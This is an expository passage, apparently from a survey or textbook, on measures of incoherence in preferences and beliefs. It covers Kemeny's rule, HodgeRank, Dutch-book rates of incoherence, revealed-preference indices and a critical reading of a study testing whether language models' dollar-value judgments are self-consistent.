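Kemeny's rule can also give a very different ranking from the one nearest to the majority's preferences. Klamler (2003), in *Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule*, gives an example with nine voters and four candidates. Candidate 1 beats candidates 2 and 3 by five votes to four, but loses to candidate 4 by six to three. Candidate 2 beats 3 and 4, and 3 beats 4, all by six to three. The ranking nearest to the majority's preferences reverses only candidate 4's win over candidate 1, so it puts candidate 1 first. Kemeny's rule weights each win by its margin, so it reverses candidate 1's two narrow wins, with a combined margin of 2, rather than candidate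 4's win, with a margin of 3. This puts candidate 1 last.

The same issue comes up when a researcher asks one agent each question nine times. Taking the majority answer for each pair and then counting reversals discards the margins, while Kemeny's rule keeps them. (Fitting a model to the choice frequencies is another way to use them.)

### Weighted reversals and HodgeRank

Stated strengths of preference can also serve as weights, as margins do. The simplest way to use them is to weight each reversal by the strength of the preference it overturns. In set X, suppose the agent prefers f to a with strength w and has every other preference with strength 1. If w is at most 4, the smallest total weight of a repair is w. If w is greater than 4, a repair has less total weight if it keeps f above a and reverses four other preferences, for example by moving f to the top.

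But weighted reversals can only detect conflicts in the order. Suppose an agent says that a is better than b by 1, b better than c by 1, and a better than c by 1. The order is consistent, so no preference needs reversing. But if these numbers are differences in utility, a should be better than c by 2.

HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, introduced, can detect this. Let Y(a,b) be the stated strength of the preference for a over b, with Y(b,a) = −Y(a,b). The method gives each option a score s so as to minimize

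Σ (s(a) − s(b) − Y(a,b))²,

where the sum runs over the pairs the agent compared. The differences in scores are the fitted part of the strengths, and what remains is cyclic. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total sum of squares of the stated strengths. The remainder as a share of this total is a measure of incoherence that doesn't depend on the units.

When the agent has compared every pair, the best score for an option is the sum of its strengths against the others, divided by the number of options. In the example, the scores are 2/3 for a, 0 for b and −2/3 for c.

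| Pair | Stated strength | Fitted strength | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| b over c | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a over c | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |

The squared remainders add up to 1/3 and the squared strengths to 3, so one ninth of the squared strength is unexplained even though the order has no cycle. If c were better than a by 1 instead, all three scores would be 0 and would explain none of it.

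The first case is not incoherent if the 1s only mean "preferred". A consistent ranking of n options, with every strength coded as 1, leaves (n − 2)/(3n) of the squared strength unexplained. This is 22% for six options and approaches a third as n grows. With this coding, the unexplained share is 58% for set X and 40% for set Y, so X looks worse, as it did when we counted cyclic triads. The two measures agree because each cyclic triad adds exactly 8/n to the unexplained sum of squares. HodgeRank therefore adds no information to the triad count unless the strengths measure more than which option is preferred.

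Its great advantage is that it is easy to compute. The scores come from an ordinary least-squares regression, even when many pairs are missing, whereas finding the fewest reversals is NP-hard. Jiang and colleagues point out that the two problems are closely related. If both the stated and the fitted strengths can only be 1 or −1, each reversed pair adds 4 to the sum of squares, so minimizing that sum means finding the fewest reversals. The problem becomes easy when the fitted strengths can vary continuously. Squaring gives a few very large discrepancies a lot of influence, so Jiang and colleagues also study a version that adds up absolute errors.

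The method also splits the cyclic remainder into two parts. One comes from inconsistencies around triangles, which Jiang and colleagues measure by the curl, Y(a,b) + Y(b,c) + Y(c,a). The other, the harmonic part, comes from inconsistencies around longer loops that don't show up in any triangle. For example, suppose an agent compares six options only with their neighbours in a ring, and prefers each to the next by 1. These comparisons contain no triangles and scores can't explain any of the pattern, so the remainder is entirely harmonic. The harmonic part is zero when the agent has compared every pair.

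Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the remainder is mostly curl, the order of closely ranked options is unreliable but the order of distant ones is sound. They imagine diners who can't agree on an order for burgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Set Y has this structure. Set X is a counterexample. Its remainder is also entirely curl, because the agent compared every pair, yet the one preference that has to change is between options at opposite ends of the list.

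### Dollar values from language models

Money is a natural unit for strength of preference. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether language models' judgments about a customer fit a single utility function. They gave each of six models a short description of what a customer wanted, such as a cheap flight even if it was less convenient, and asked two kinds of question. An item query asks for the most the customer would pay for an item. An offer-pair query describes two items with prices and asks how much to add to the second price to make the customer indifferent between the two offers. A negative answer means the second item would have to become cheaper.

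Let U(x) be the dollar value of item x. Ford and colleagues assume that an offer of x at price p is worth U(x) − p. The answer to an item query should then be U(x), and the answer for an offer of x at price p and another of y at price q should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

The test covered 19 flights, 21 apartments, and hotel rooms with three different ratings. Each domain had three customer descriptions, giving nine groups of queries per model. Ford and colleagues collected the answers in July 2026. Each model answered 300 queries 15 times, for a total of 27,000 answers across all models.

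For each group, they used least squares to find the dollar values that best fit the average answers. They put no restriction on the values, so a bad fit can't come from a wrong assumption about how much customers care about things like legroom or travel time. They measured incoherence by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between the average answers and the fitted ones.

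Random variation in the answers would produce some error even if a model's underlying averages were perfectly consistent. Ford and colleagues used a bootstrap test to allow for this:

1. They subtracted each query's average from its answers, which left only the variation around that average.
2. They drew new samples from this variation and added them to the answers that the fitted dollar values predict. This produced artificial data from a consistent agent that was as noisy as the model.
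3. They fitted new dollar values to the artificial data and calculated the RMSE again.
4. They repeated this 2,000 times and checked how often the artificial RMSE was at least as large as the real one.

Because they tested nine groups per model, they rejected consistency in a group only if the p-value was at most 0.0056. They rejected it in all nine groups for five of the models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B.

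They also ran two local checks. The path check compares a direct offer-pair answer with the sum of two answers that go through an intermediate offer, and the difference is the curl around that triangle of offers. The format check compares an offer-pair answer with the one that two item queries imply, which is also a triangle, with "buy nothing" as its third corner. A comparison fails if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

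| Model | RMSE, flights | RMSE, apartments | RMSE, hotels | Failed path checks (of 96) | Failed format checks (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 40% | 65% |
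| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 6% | 42% |

The percentages in brackets are relative to the average listed price. Every model failed the format check more often than the path check, so the biggest problem is that the two kinds of question produce different dollar values. In 2% to 12.5% of the format comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods favoured different offers by more than sampling error could explain. On four test paths, every model's average discrepancy was also larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. For GPT-OSS 120B, the discrepancy rose from 8% of the price with 2 steps to 36% with 16.

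Some comparisons within the table are unreliable. The RMSE includes sampling noise as well as lasting inconsistency, so a model with more variable answers gets a higher RMSE. Qwen's error on apartments was larger than Claude's, but the test could not distinguish it from noise for any of the three customers. Qwen's few failures don't show that it is more coherent, because noise also makes inconsistency harder to detect. Hotels may look worse than flights partly because the fit can adjust only three dollar values to explain 23 hotel queries, compared with 19 to explain 38 flight queries.

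### How much depends on utility being linear in money

The formula U(x) − p implies that a dollar is worth the same to the customer however much they have already spent. A customer can violate this and still have a utility function. Suppose a customer has $1,000, and the utility of an outcome is the money they have left, multiplied by 2 if they get room x and by 4 if they get room y. They would pay at most $500 for x, because 2 × 500 = 1,000, and at most $750 for y, so the item queries put y $250 ahead. If both rooms are instead offered at $100, x gives a utility of 2 × 900 = 1,800. Room y gives the same utility when the customer has $450 left, so its price can rise by $450, to $550, before they prefer x. The format check would record an inconsistency of $450 − $250 = $200, even though the customer's preferences are consistent.

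The path check and reversals between offers have the same weakness. This customer prefers y at $400 to x at $100, since 4 × 600 is more than 2 × 900, but the item queries imply a gain of $400 from x and only $350 from y.

The results therefore count only against a single utility function that is linear in money. The abstract makes the broader claim that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the judgments. Ford and colleagues list wealth effects and binding budgets among the limitations, and some of their customer descriptions suggest a budget. One apartment hunter wants to stay within "a reasonable rental budget", and a hotel guest would pay more for quality, though "not without limit".

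This probably doesn't explain everything, however. The effect is large in the example because the rooms cost so much of the customer's money. If a customer with the same kind of utility function had $50,000 and would pay at most $300 for one flight and $500 for another, then with both flights at $100, the offer-pair answer would be about $201, compared with $200 from the item queries. The models' typical errors on flights were $8 to $18. The value of money could explain these errors only if the models answered as if customers had small, fixed travel budgets.

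The misfit still matters for software that treats a model's dollar answers as interchangeable, because it relies on the same assumption. The misfit doesn't show that the models are less consistent than people, since Ford and colleagues collected no human answers. It also doesn't measure how coherent the models' own preferences are, because the models were judging what someone else would pay.

A different path check could avoid the assumption by starting each step at the indifference price found in the previous step. The customer with $1,000 is indifferent between x at $100 and y at $550. If a third room, z, multiplies the remaining money by 8, they are also indifferent between y at $550 and z at $775. Comparing x at $100 directly with z also gives $775. The two routes must give the same price for any utility function that falls as the price rises, so a mismatch larger than sampling error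 would be evidence of incoherence, whatever a dollar is worth to the customer. The paths that Ford and colleagues used start each step from a listed price, so their results can't distinguish incoherence from a failure of the assumption.

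## The rate of guaranteed loss from incoherent betting prices

The diner and the stamp collector lost money by trading in a circle. An agent can also be certain to lose money by betting at prices that are inconsistent with each other. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used a betting game to show which prices guarantee a loss, and later authors used that loss to measure incoherence.

### De Finetti's game

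An agent names a price p for a bet that pays $1 if an event A happens and nothing otherwise. An opponent then chooses a stake α, and the agent receives

α(I − p),

where I is 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. If α is positive, the agent buys α of these bets at its own price. If α is negative, the agent sells them at that price. The agent must accept either side. It names prices for several events, and the opponent can combine bets on any of them. A combination that costs the agent money however the events turn out is a sure loss, or "Dutch book".

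De Finetti proved that the opponent can force a sure loss exactly when no probability function matches the prices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, state the theorem for bets on quantities other than events as well. To avoid a sure loss, the prices of these quantities must be their expected values under a single probability function.

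The easy half of the theorem is that if a probability function P matches the prices, no combination of bets loses money in every case. Under P, each bet has an expected value of α(P(A) − p) = 0, so every combination also has an expected value of zero. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value. The other half follows from a linear program described below.

Suppose an agent posts a price of $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if A is true, and the same price for a bet that pays $1 if A is false. No probability function matches these prices, because the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1. An opponent can sell the agent both bets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays $1, so the agent is certain to lose $0.20.

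### From a loss to a rate

The 20 cents can't serve as a degree of incoherence because, like the stamp collector's loss, it depends on the stakes. Doubling them to $2 would double the loss, although the agent's prices would be the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, therefore treated each bet as an investment by both parties and divided the sure loss by the amount invested. They later added a neutral version. For a single bet, the three ways to measure the amount are:

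- the agent's escrow, which is the most the agent could lose on the bet;
- the opponent's escrow, which is the most the opponent could lose on it;
- the neutral total, which is the size of the stake, ignoring its sign.

If the agent buys a bet at a price p between 0 and 1, its escrow is αp and the opponent's is α(1 − p). If the agent sells the bet, the two amounts are swapped. In both cases they add up to the stake, α.

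To measure a combination, we add up the amounts for the separate bets. Treating the combination as one large bet, and using the most the agent could lose on it, would not work. The agent in the example loses exactly 20 cents on the pair of bets, so its escrow for the pair would be 20 cents and the rate would be 100%. The rate would still be 100% if the prices were 0.51 and 0.51. As Schervish and colleagues point out, adding gains and losses together is already part of measuring incoherence.

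The rate of incoherence is the largest value of

sure loss ÷ total amount

that the opponent can achieve by choosing the stakes. In the example, equal stakes are best for the opponent on all three measures. With stakes of $1, they give:

| Measure of size | Total amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral total | $1 + $1 = $2.00 | 1/10 |
| Agent's escrow | $0.60 + $0.60 = $1.20 | 1/6 |
| Opponent's escrow | $0.40 + $0.40 = $0.80 | 1/4 |

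In this literature, "bookie" can mean either side of the bet. Schervish and colleagues call the agent whose prices they are measuring the "bookie" and the opponent the "gambler", so 1/6 is the rate for the bookie's escrow. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, use "bookie" for the opponent.

There are other reasonable ways to combine the amounts besides adding them. Schervish and colleagues list seven conditions that a method should satisfy. For example, the order of the bets must not matter, and the combined amount must not exceed the sum of the separate amounts. The conditions allow any combined amount from that of the biggest single bet up to the sum. Using the amount for the biggest bet instead of the sum doubles all three rates in the example, to 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2.

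### The linear program

The opponent's problem is easy to write down. For each event i, let b(i) be the stake on bets that the agent buys and s(i) the stake on bets that it sells, with neither negative. The opponent maximizes the loss ℓ subject to

Σ (b(i) − s(i)) × (I(i) − p(i)) ≤ −ℓ for every possible outcome, and

Σ (b(i) + s(i)) ≤ 1.

The last line limits the neutral total to 1, which has the same effect as dividing the loss by that total, because the two grow in proportion. For the agent's escrow, the line becomes Σ [p(i)b(i) + (1 − p(i))s(i)] ≤ 1. For the opponent's escrow, p(i) and 1 − p(i) change places.

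Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) shows that the dual of the neutral version gives the distance ε from the prices to the nearest probability function P, where distance is the largest gap between P and the prices on any single event. The neutral rate therefore equals ε.

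The rate can't be higher than ε. The agent's expected payoff under P is Σ α(i)(P(i) − p(i)). If every price is within ε of P and the absolute values of the stakes add up to 1, this is at least −ε. So in some outcome the agent loses at most ε, and its sure loss can't be greater than that. By the duality theorem, the opponent can always reach this limit. This also proves the other half of de Finetti's theorem for finite lists of events, because if no probability function matches the prices, ε is greater than zero and the opponent can force a loss.

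In the example, moving both prices from 0.6 to 0.5 makes them coherent, and the largest change, 0.1, equals the neutral rate. The two escrow versions measure proportional changes. The agent stakes 60 cents on each bet, and cutting that to 50 is a reduction of one sixth. The opponent stakes 40 cents, and raising that to 50 is an increase of one quarter. De Bona and Finger credit Robert Nau with noticing similar connections in 1981.

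The program is small when the possible outcomes are few enough to list, but n basic statements can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations. Even deciding whether any probability function matches the prices is NP-complete, so, as with the reversal distance, no known method is fast in every case. Methods that add outcomes to the program only as needed can still handle thousands of prices.

### Agents that the rates rank differently

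The choice of escrow can change which of two agents has the higher rate of guaranteed loss. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen. One agent prices a bet on each event at 13/30, so its prices add up to 1.3. Another prices each at 7/30, for a total of 0.7. The opponent sells all three bets to the agent with the high prices and buys all three from the agent with the low prices. With stakes of $1, each agent loses 30 cents.

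| Rate of loss relative to | Prices adding up to 1.3 | Prices adding up to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's escrow | 0.3/1.3 = 23% | 0.3/2.3 = 13% |
| Opponent's escrow | 0.3/1.7 = 18% | 0.3/0.7 = 43% |
| Neutral total | 0.3/3 = 10% | 0.3/3 = 10% |

The agent with the high prices is more incoherent relative to its own escrow, while the agent with the low prices is much more incoherent relative to the opponent's escrow. The neutral rate is the same for both. An agent that sells a bet at a low price puts up most of the stake itself, so its loss is small compared with what it risks and large compared with what the opponent risks. Using the agent's escrow shows how fast the agent loses the money it commits, and using the opponent's escrow shows the return on exploiting the agent. Neither is obviously the right measure of the degree of incoherence.

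Two sets of prices with the same total can also have different rates of loss. Schervish and colleagues compare prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for the three events with prices of 0.5 each. Both sets add up to 1.5 and have a rate of 1/3 relative to the agent's escrow. But against the first set, the opponent can get a higher rate relative to their own escrow by ignoring the third event. The agent then loses 30 cents while the opponent risks 70 cents, a rate of 3/7, compared with 1/3 for the second set.

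The escrow rates don't distinguish small errors from large ones when an event is certain or impossible. An agent that pays one cent for a bet on an impossible event loses the whole cent, which is 100% of its escrow, and an agent that pays 90 cents also loses 100%. The opponent risks nothing in either case, so the rate relative to the opponent's escrow is infinite. The neutral rates are 0.01 and 0.9, which seem much more sensible.

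Every mathematical statement is either certain or impossible, so an agent that prices a bet on some distant digit of π being 7 at 0.1 is, strictly speaking, incoherent. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence as a guide to this kind of uncertainty. For a single digit, though, the neutral rate is the distance between the price and the bet's true value, 0 or 1, and an opponent has to know the digit to exploit the agent. Whether we should call this incoherence or ignorance depends on which outcomes we regard as possible.

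### Testing at a fixed significance level

Many scientists test every hypothesis at the same significance level, usually 0.05. The level is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. Statisticians have long known that using the same level for every test is incoherent. In *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) wanted to distinguish slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

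Classical statisticians don't post betting prices for hypotheses, so Schervish and colleagues inferred prices from preferences between tests. In their example, a measurement has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation and a mean of 0 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. A wrong conclusion of either kind results in a loss of 1. The statistician always prefers the best test at level 0.05.

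1. Suppose the standard deviation is 1. Moving from level 0.05 to level 0.1 would add 0.05 to the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, but it would take about 0.13 off the probability of missing a true alternative. Refusing this change makes sense only if the null hypothesis has a probability of at least 0.7217. The statistician is in effect willing to buy a bet on the null hypothesis at that price.
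2. Suppose the standard deviation is 2. Moving from level 0.05 to level 0.01 would cut the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis by 0.04 and raise the probability of missing a true alternative by about 0.09. Refusing this change makes sense only if the null hypothesis has a probability of at most 0.6975. The statistician is in effect willing to sell the bet at that price.
3. Buying at 0.7217 and selling at 0.6975 loses 0.0242 whichever hypothesis is true. The agent's escrow is 0.7217 + 0.3025 = 1.0242, so the rate is 0.0236.

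An opponent who chooses the alternative tests more carefully can raise the rate to 0.0834. The 0.05 test is the best one for somebody who gives the null hypothesis a prior probability of 0.7586 when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.6676 when it is 2. So the statistician acts as if the instrument's precision affected the hypothesis's prior probability. If p and q are the higher and lower of these probabilities, the highest rate from two such trades is (p − q)/(1 + p − q). The rate of 0.0834 is about half that of the agent who pays 0.6 each for A and not-A, measured in the same way.

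The rate can also be zero for procedures that are hard to defend. If the null hypothesis is that the mean is exactly 0 and the alternative is that it isn't, no finite set of trades between the standard tests produces a sure loss, even if the statistician picks the levels arbitrarily. But to justify using the same level whatever the precision, the statistician would need very odd prior beliefs, with all the probability at exactly 0, closer to 0 than any positive distance, or farther from 0 than any finite distance.

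Malinsky observes in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk* that such arguments have rarely persuaded scientists who aren't already Bayesians, partly because many don't see what gambling theorems have to do with research. Deriving the bets from preferences between tests partly answers this objection. But the sure loss appears only when we add the two trades with weights of about 5.6 and 7.6. A scientist who regards the two experiments as separate could reasonably deny that errors in one can make up for errors in the other at any fixed rate.

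### Staffel's case for measuring overall incoherence

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues for limiting the bets differently, because dividing by the sum of the stakes measures only the worst part of an agent's prices, where the opponent can put all the money. If the agent prices something certain at zero, the neutral rate is 1, whatever its other prices are. An agent that prices heads and tails at 0.6 each has a neutral rate of 0.1, whether it makes this mistake for one coin or for ten separate coins.

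Staffel instead limits each bet to a stake of 1 and lets the opponent make as many bets as there are prices, so the first agent can lose 0.2 and the second can lose 2. The largest sure loss is then the Manhattan distance from the prices to the nearest probability function, which is the smallest total change that makes the prices coherent. The proof is the same as before, except that it uses the sum of the gaps instead of the largest gap.

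An earlier version of her measure allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1. De Bona and Finger found that it misses some incoherent agents. Suppose an agent gives a price of 0.3 to x, 0.3 to y, 0.3 to both happening, and 0.2 to exactly one of them happening. The probabilities of x and y must add up to twice the probability of both plus the probability of exactly one, but here the first sum is 0.6 and the second is 0.8. To exploit this, the opponent needs a stake of 1 on "both" and stakes of one half on the other three bets. The agent then loses 0.1 for certain, while no combination of whole-number stakes produces a sure loss. Allowing every stake between −1 and 1 solves the problem.

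The Manhattan distance can distinguish between ways of changing one's mind, even for an agent that is already incoherent. De Bona and Staffel describe two agents, Jane and Clara, with the same degrees of belief: 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should add up to the third, so an opponent can make either agent lose 0.1 for certain. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to give A a probability of 0.5 and Clara plans to give it 0.3. When an opponent who knows these plans adds bets that depend on them, Jane's sure loss stays the same but Clara's rises to 0.23. A pass-or-fail test would classify both agents as incoherent with or without their plans.

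The Manhattan distance grows with the number of prices an agent names, and adding a price can never reduce it, so it is a fair way to compare agents only when they have priced the same events. When they have, it seems to be the better measure of an agent's overall incoherence, while the neutral rate measures how bad the agent's worst inconsistency is.

### Does a lower sure loss mean better decisions?

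Staffel also wants to explain why it is good to become less incoherent when perfect coherence is out of reach. One of her answers is that moving towards coherence in the right way reduces the sure loss, so the agent's beliefs become better at guiding action. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek argues that a smaller sure loss doesn't guarantee better guidance.

His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but prices both heads and tails at 0.2. His neutral rate is 0.3. The nearest coherent prices, measured by squared differences, are 0.5 and 0.5. Now Joshua has to choose between two options:

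| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

At the true chances, F is worth 3.8 on average and G is worth 4.6. Joshua correctly chooses G if he uses his price for heads, but chooses F if he uses his price for tails. After changing his prices to 0.5 and 0.5, he chooses F either way, so becoming perfectly coherent has made him worse at this decision. Konek also considers prices of 0.2 for heads and 0.794 for tails. These allow a small sure loss, but at the true chances they lead to choices at least as good as those from 0.5 and 0.5 in every decision between two options that depend on the coin, and sometimes better.

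Two changes that reduce the rate of guaranteed loss equally can differ in how accurate they make the prices. Joshua could halve his rate to 0.15 by moving both prices to 0.35, or by leaving heads at 0.2 and raising tails to 0.5. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the prices and the outcomes, counted as 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. At the true chances, the expected score is 0.545 for the first change and 0.41 for the second.

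Konek proposes measuring the practical value of beliefs with strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, an agent who thinks an event has probability p expects the best score only by reporting p. Konek derives these rules from decisions by averaging how much worse an agent does by acting on a belief than by choosing the best option. The average depends on which decisions the agent is likely to face, and he considers only decisions between two options. A sure loss still shows that something is wrong, because some coherent set of beliefs would guide action better whatever happened.

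He is right that a lower rate doesn't guarantee better decisions. Conspiracy theorists can be as coherent as expert forecasters. But a scoring rule also measures knowledge of the world, so it wouldn't be a better measure of coherence alone. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that, with suitable pairs of measures, some ways of becoming less incoherent always make beliefs more accurate. Joshua's move to 0.5 and 0.5 is one of them, since it lowers his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, though it isn't the best change for someone who knows the chances.

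### What betting prices leave out

All these measures treat prices in money as degrees of belief, which works only if a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every outcome. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her after a fire as otherwise. For a small bet that pays $1 if there is a fire, she would pay 0.02/(0.02 + 0.99), or about 2 cents. For a bet that pays $1 if there is no fire, she would pay about 98 cents. Her prices are coherent and her rate of guaranteed loss is zero, but anyone who treated those prices as her beliefs would conclude that she thought a fire was about twice as likely as she does.

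The rate also doesn't measure preferences between things the agent hasn't priced. The agent with set Y has cyclic preferences among holidays, but it could still price heads and tails at 50 cents each, and every other bet in line with a single probability function, so its rate of incoherence would be zero. An opponent would have to offer it trades between the holidays themselves to profit from the cycle.

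## Losses from cyclic preferences and inconsistent purchases

Suppose an opponent does offer trades between the holidays to the agent with set Y. The agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. It starts with a ticket for a and will pay a dollar to swap any holiday for one it prefers.

| Trade | The agent gives up | The agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and $1 | c | $1 |
| 2 | c and $1 | b | $2 |
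| 3 | b and $1 | a | $3 |

Like the diner and the stamp collector, the agent ends up where it started but with less money, which is called a money pump. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward credits the argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J.C.C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

### A ranking alone gives no amount

The price of a dollar per swap is an assumption. The preference c ≻ a means only that the agent would rather have c than a. The agent might pay a thousand dollars for the swap, a cent, or nothing. An agent that always compares money first, and considers the holidays only when the amounts are equal, can have the same cycle without ever losing money.

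Measuring the loss requires knowing the most the agent would pay for each swap. One round of the money pump costs the agent the sum of these amounts, which is the curl that HodgeRank measures around a triangle. By contrast, the smallest repair that removes the cycle depends only on its weakest preference. Suppose the agent would pay $500 to move from b to a, $500 to move from c to b, and $1 to move from a to c. A round costs $1,001, but the smallest repair reverses only the $1 preference.

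A trader can repeat the cycle as often as the agent allows, so the total loss must be divided by something, as it was with bets. The simplest divisor is the number of trades, but if every swap is worth a dollar to the agent, every cycle loses exactly a dollar per trade. Sets X and Y then have the same rate as every other set with a cycle, so the rate only distinguishes sets with a cycle from sets without one, as the yes-or-no test did.

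Another approach lets the trader use each preference only once. In set X, every cycle contains f ≻ a, so the trader can complete only one cycle. The longest cycle passes through all six options and earns the trader $6. In set Y, the trader can take $3 from the cycle among the holidays and $3 from the cycle among the dental procedures, which is also $6. The total is the same even though X needs one reversal and Y needs two. The total also grows with the number of options, even when a single reversal would repair the set. If an agent ranks 100 options consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, a trader can take $100.

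### Purchases supply the amounts

Economists usually study purchases, which come with prices. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost less, she reveals that she prefers the first, and the difference in cost is a natural measure of how strongly she prefers it. If the two cost the same, she reveals only that she likes the first at least as much. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an increasing, continuous utility function can explain a finite record of purchases exactly when the record has no cycle of revealed preferences in which the consumer bought at least one bundle when the next in the cycle would have cost less. This condition is called the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

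Take a consumer who makes two purchases of two goods:

- When the prices are $2 and $1, she buys two units of the first good and one of the second.
- When the prices are $1 and $2, she buys one unit of the first good and two of the second.

She bought each bundle for $5 when she could have bought the other for $4. She has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, so no utility function fits her choices. At least four indices measure how serious this inconsistency is.

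Afriat's efficiency index (1973) shrinks every budget by the same proportion before looking for revealed preferences. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, define it as the highest fraction (strictly, the least upper bound) of spending at which a utility function can explain the choices. At 80%, each budget is $4, which is exactly what the other bundle costs, so neither preference is strict any more and the index is 0.8. Chen, Liu and colleagues used this index for the supermarket customers.

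Houtman and Maks (1985) instead look for the largest consistent subset of the purchases. Here that subset contains one of the two purchases, so their index is 0.5.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the money pump index, which divides the profit a trader could make from a consumer's inconsistent purchases by the amount she spends. Suppose she buys each of two bundles for $5 when the other costs $4. A trader could buy each bundle for $4 while she is buying the other, then sell it to her for $5 when she wants it. The trader would make $2 on the $10 she spends, so the index is 0.2.

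*Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) introduces the minimum cost index. The index is based on the lowest total cost of removing enough revealed preferences to break every cycle. Removing a preference costs the difference in price between the two bundles. In the example, removing either preference costs $1, and dividing by $10 gives an index of 0.1.

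Echenique and colleagues divide by the spending on the purchases in the cycle, while Dean and Martin divide by all the spending in the record. The two divisors are equal here only because both purchases belong to the cycle. Suppose the consumer also makes eight $5 purchases that are not part of any violation. The money pump index is still 0.2 and the efficiency index is still 0.8, but the minimum cost index falls to 1/50 = 0.02 and the Houtman–Maks index rises to 0.9.

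The indices also treat unequal savings differently. In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, an earlier version of their paper, Dean and Martin (2011) describe two consumers who each make two $10 purchases that contradict each other. Consumer A could have bought the other bundle for $2 less at one purchase and $3 less at the other. Consumer B could have saved $2 and $1 in the same way.

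| | First example | Consumer A | Consumer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible savings at the two purchases | 20% and 20% | 20% and 30% | 20% and 10% |
| Houtman–Maks index (1 is consistent) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency index (1 is consistent) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Money pump index (0 is consistent) | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Minimum cost index (0 is consistent) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The Houtman–Maks index doesn't depend on the amounts. The efficiency and minimum cost indices depend only on the smaller saving, so they have the same values for consumer A as in the first example. The money pump index depends on both savings.

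### Records with several cycles

When a record contains several violations, Echenique and colleagues calculate the index for each and report the mean or median. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, show that such an average can rise when a consumer becomes more consistent. They extend the first example with a third purchase of 5/3 units of each good at prices of $2 and $1. The record then has four violating cycles, worth $2, $2, $1 and $1, for an average of $1.50. A tiny change to the third purchase removes the two $1 cycles and raises the average to $2.

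They propose measuring the most that a trader could extract from the whole record, using each purchase once and never losing money on any of them. In the example, this total is $2 both before and after the change. The largest single pump can understate the total. In another of their examples, the largest pump is worth $5, but a trader who instead runs two separate $4 pumps makes $8.

If the trader may lose money on one purchase to make more on another, even a consistent consumer can lose. Someone who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost $1, and two of each in the festive season when both cost $2, is consistent. A trader who sells her these goods, but buys two of each in the first period and one of each in the second, loses $2 and then makes $4, ending up $2 ahead. Lanier and colleagues show that only consumers with a utility function linear in money are safe from this kind of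 trader. Ford and colleagues also assumed linear utility in their tests of language models' dollar values.

### Counting swaps when there are no prices

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) define a swaps index that does not involve money. For a given ranking, they count the available options ranked above the chosen one in each choice, then add up these counts, weighting each by how often that kind of choice occurs. The index is the lowest total across all rankings.

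If every menu contains two options and the agent sees each pair once, the lowest total is the reversal distance, so it is 1 for set X and 2 for set Y. With larger menus, the index also reflects how bad a choice is. Suppose an agent's pairwise choices fit the ranking a, b, c, d. Picking b from all four options then adds one swap, and picking d adds three. Houtman and Maks would discard one choice in either case.

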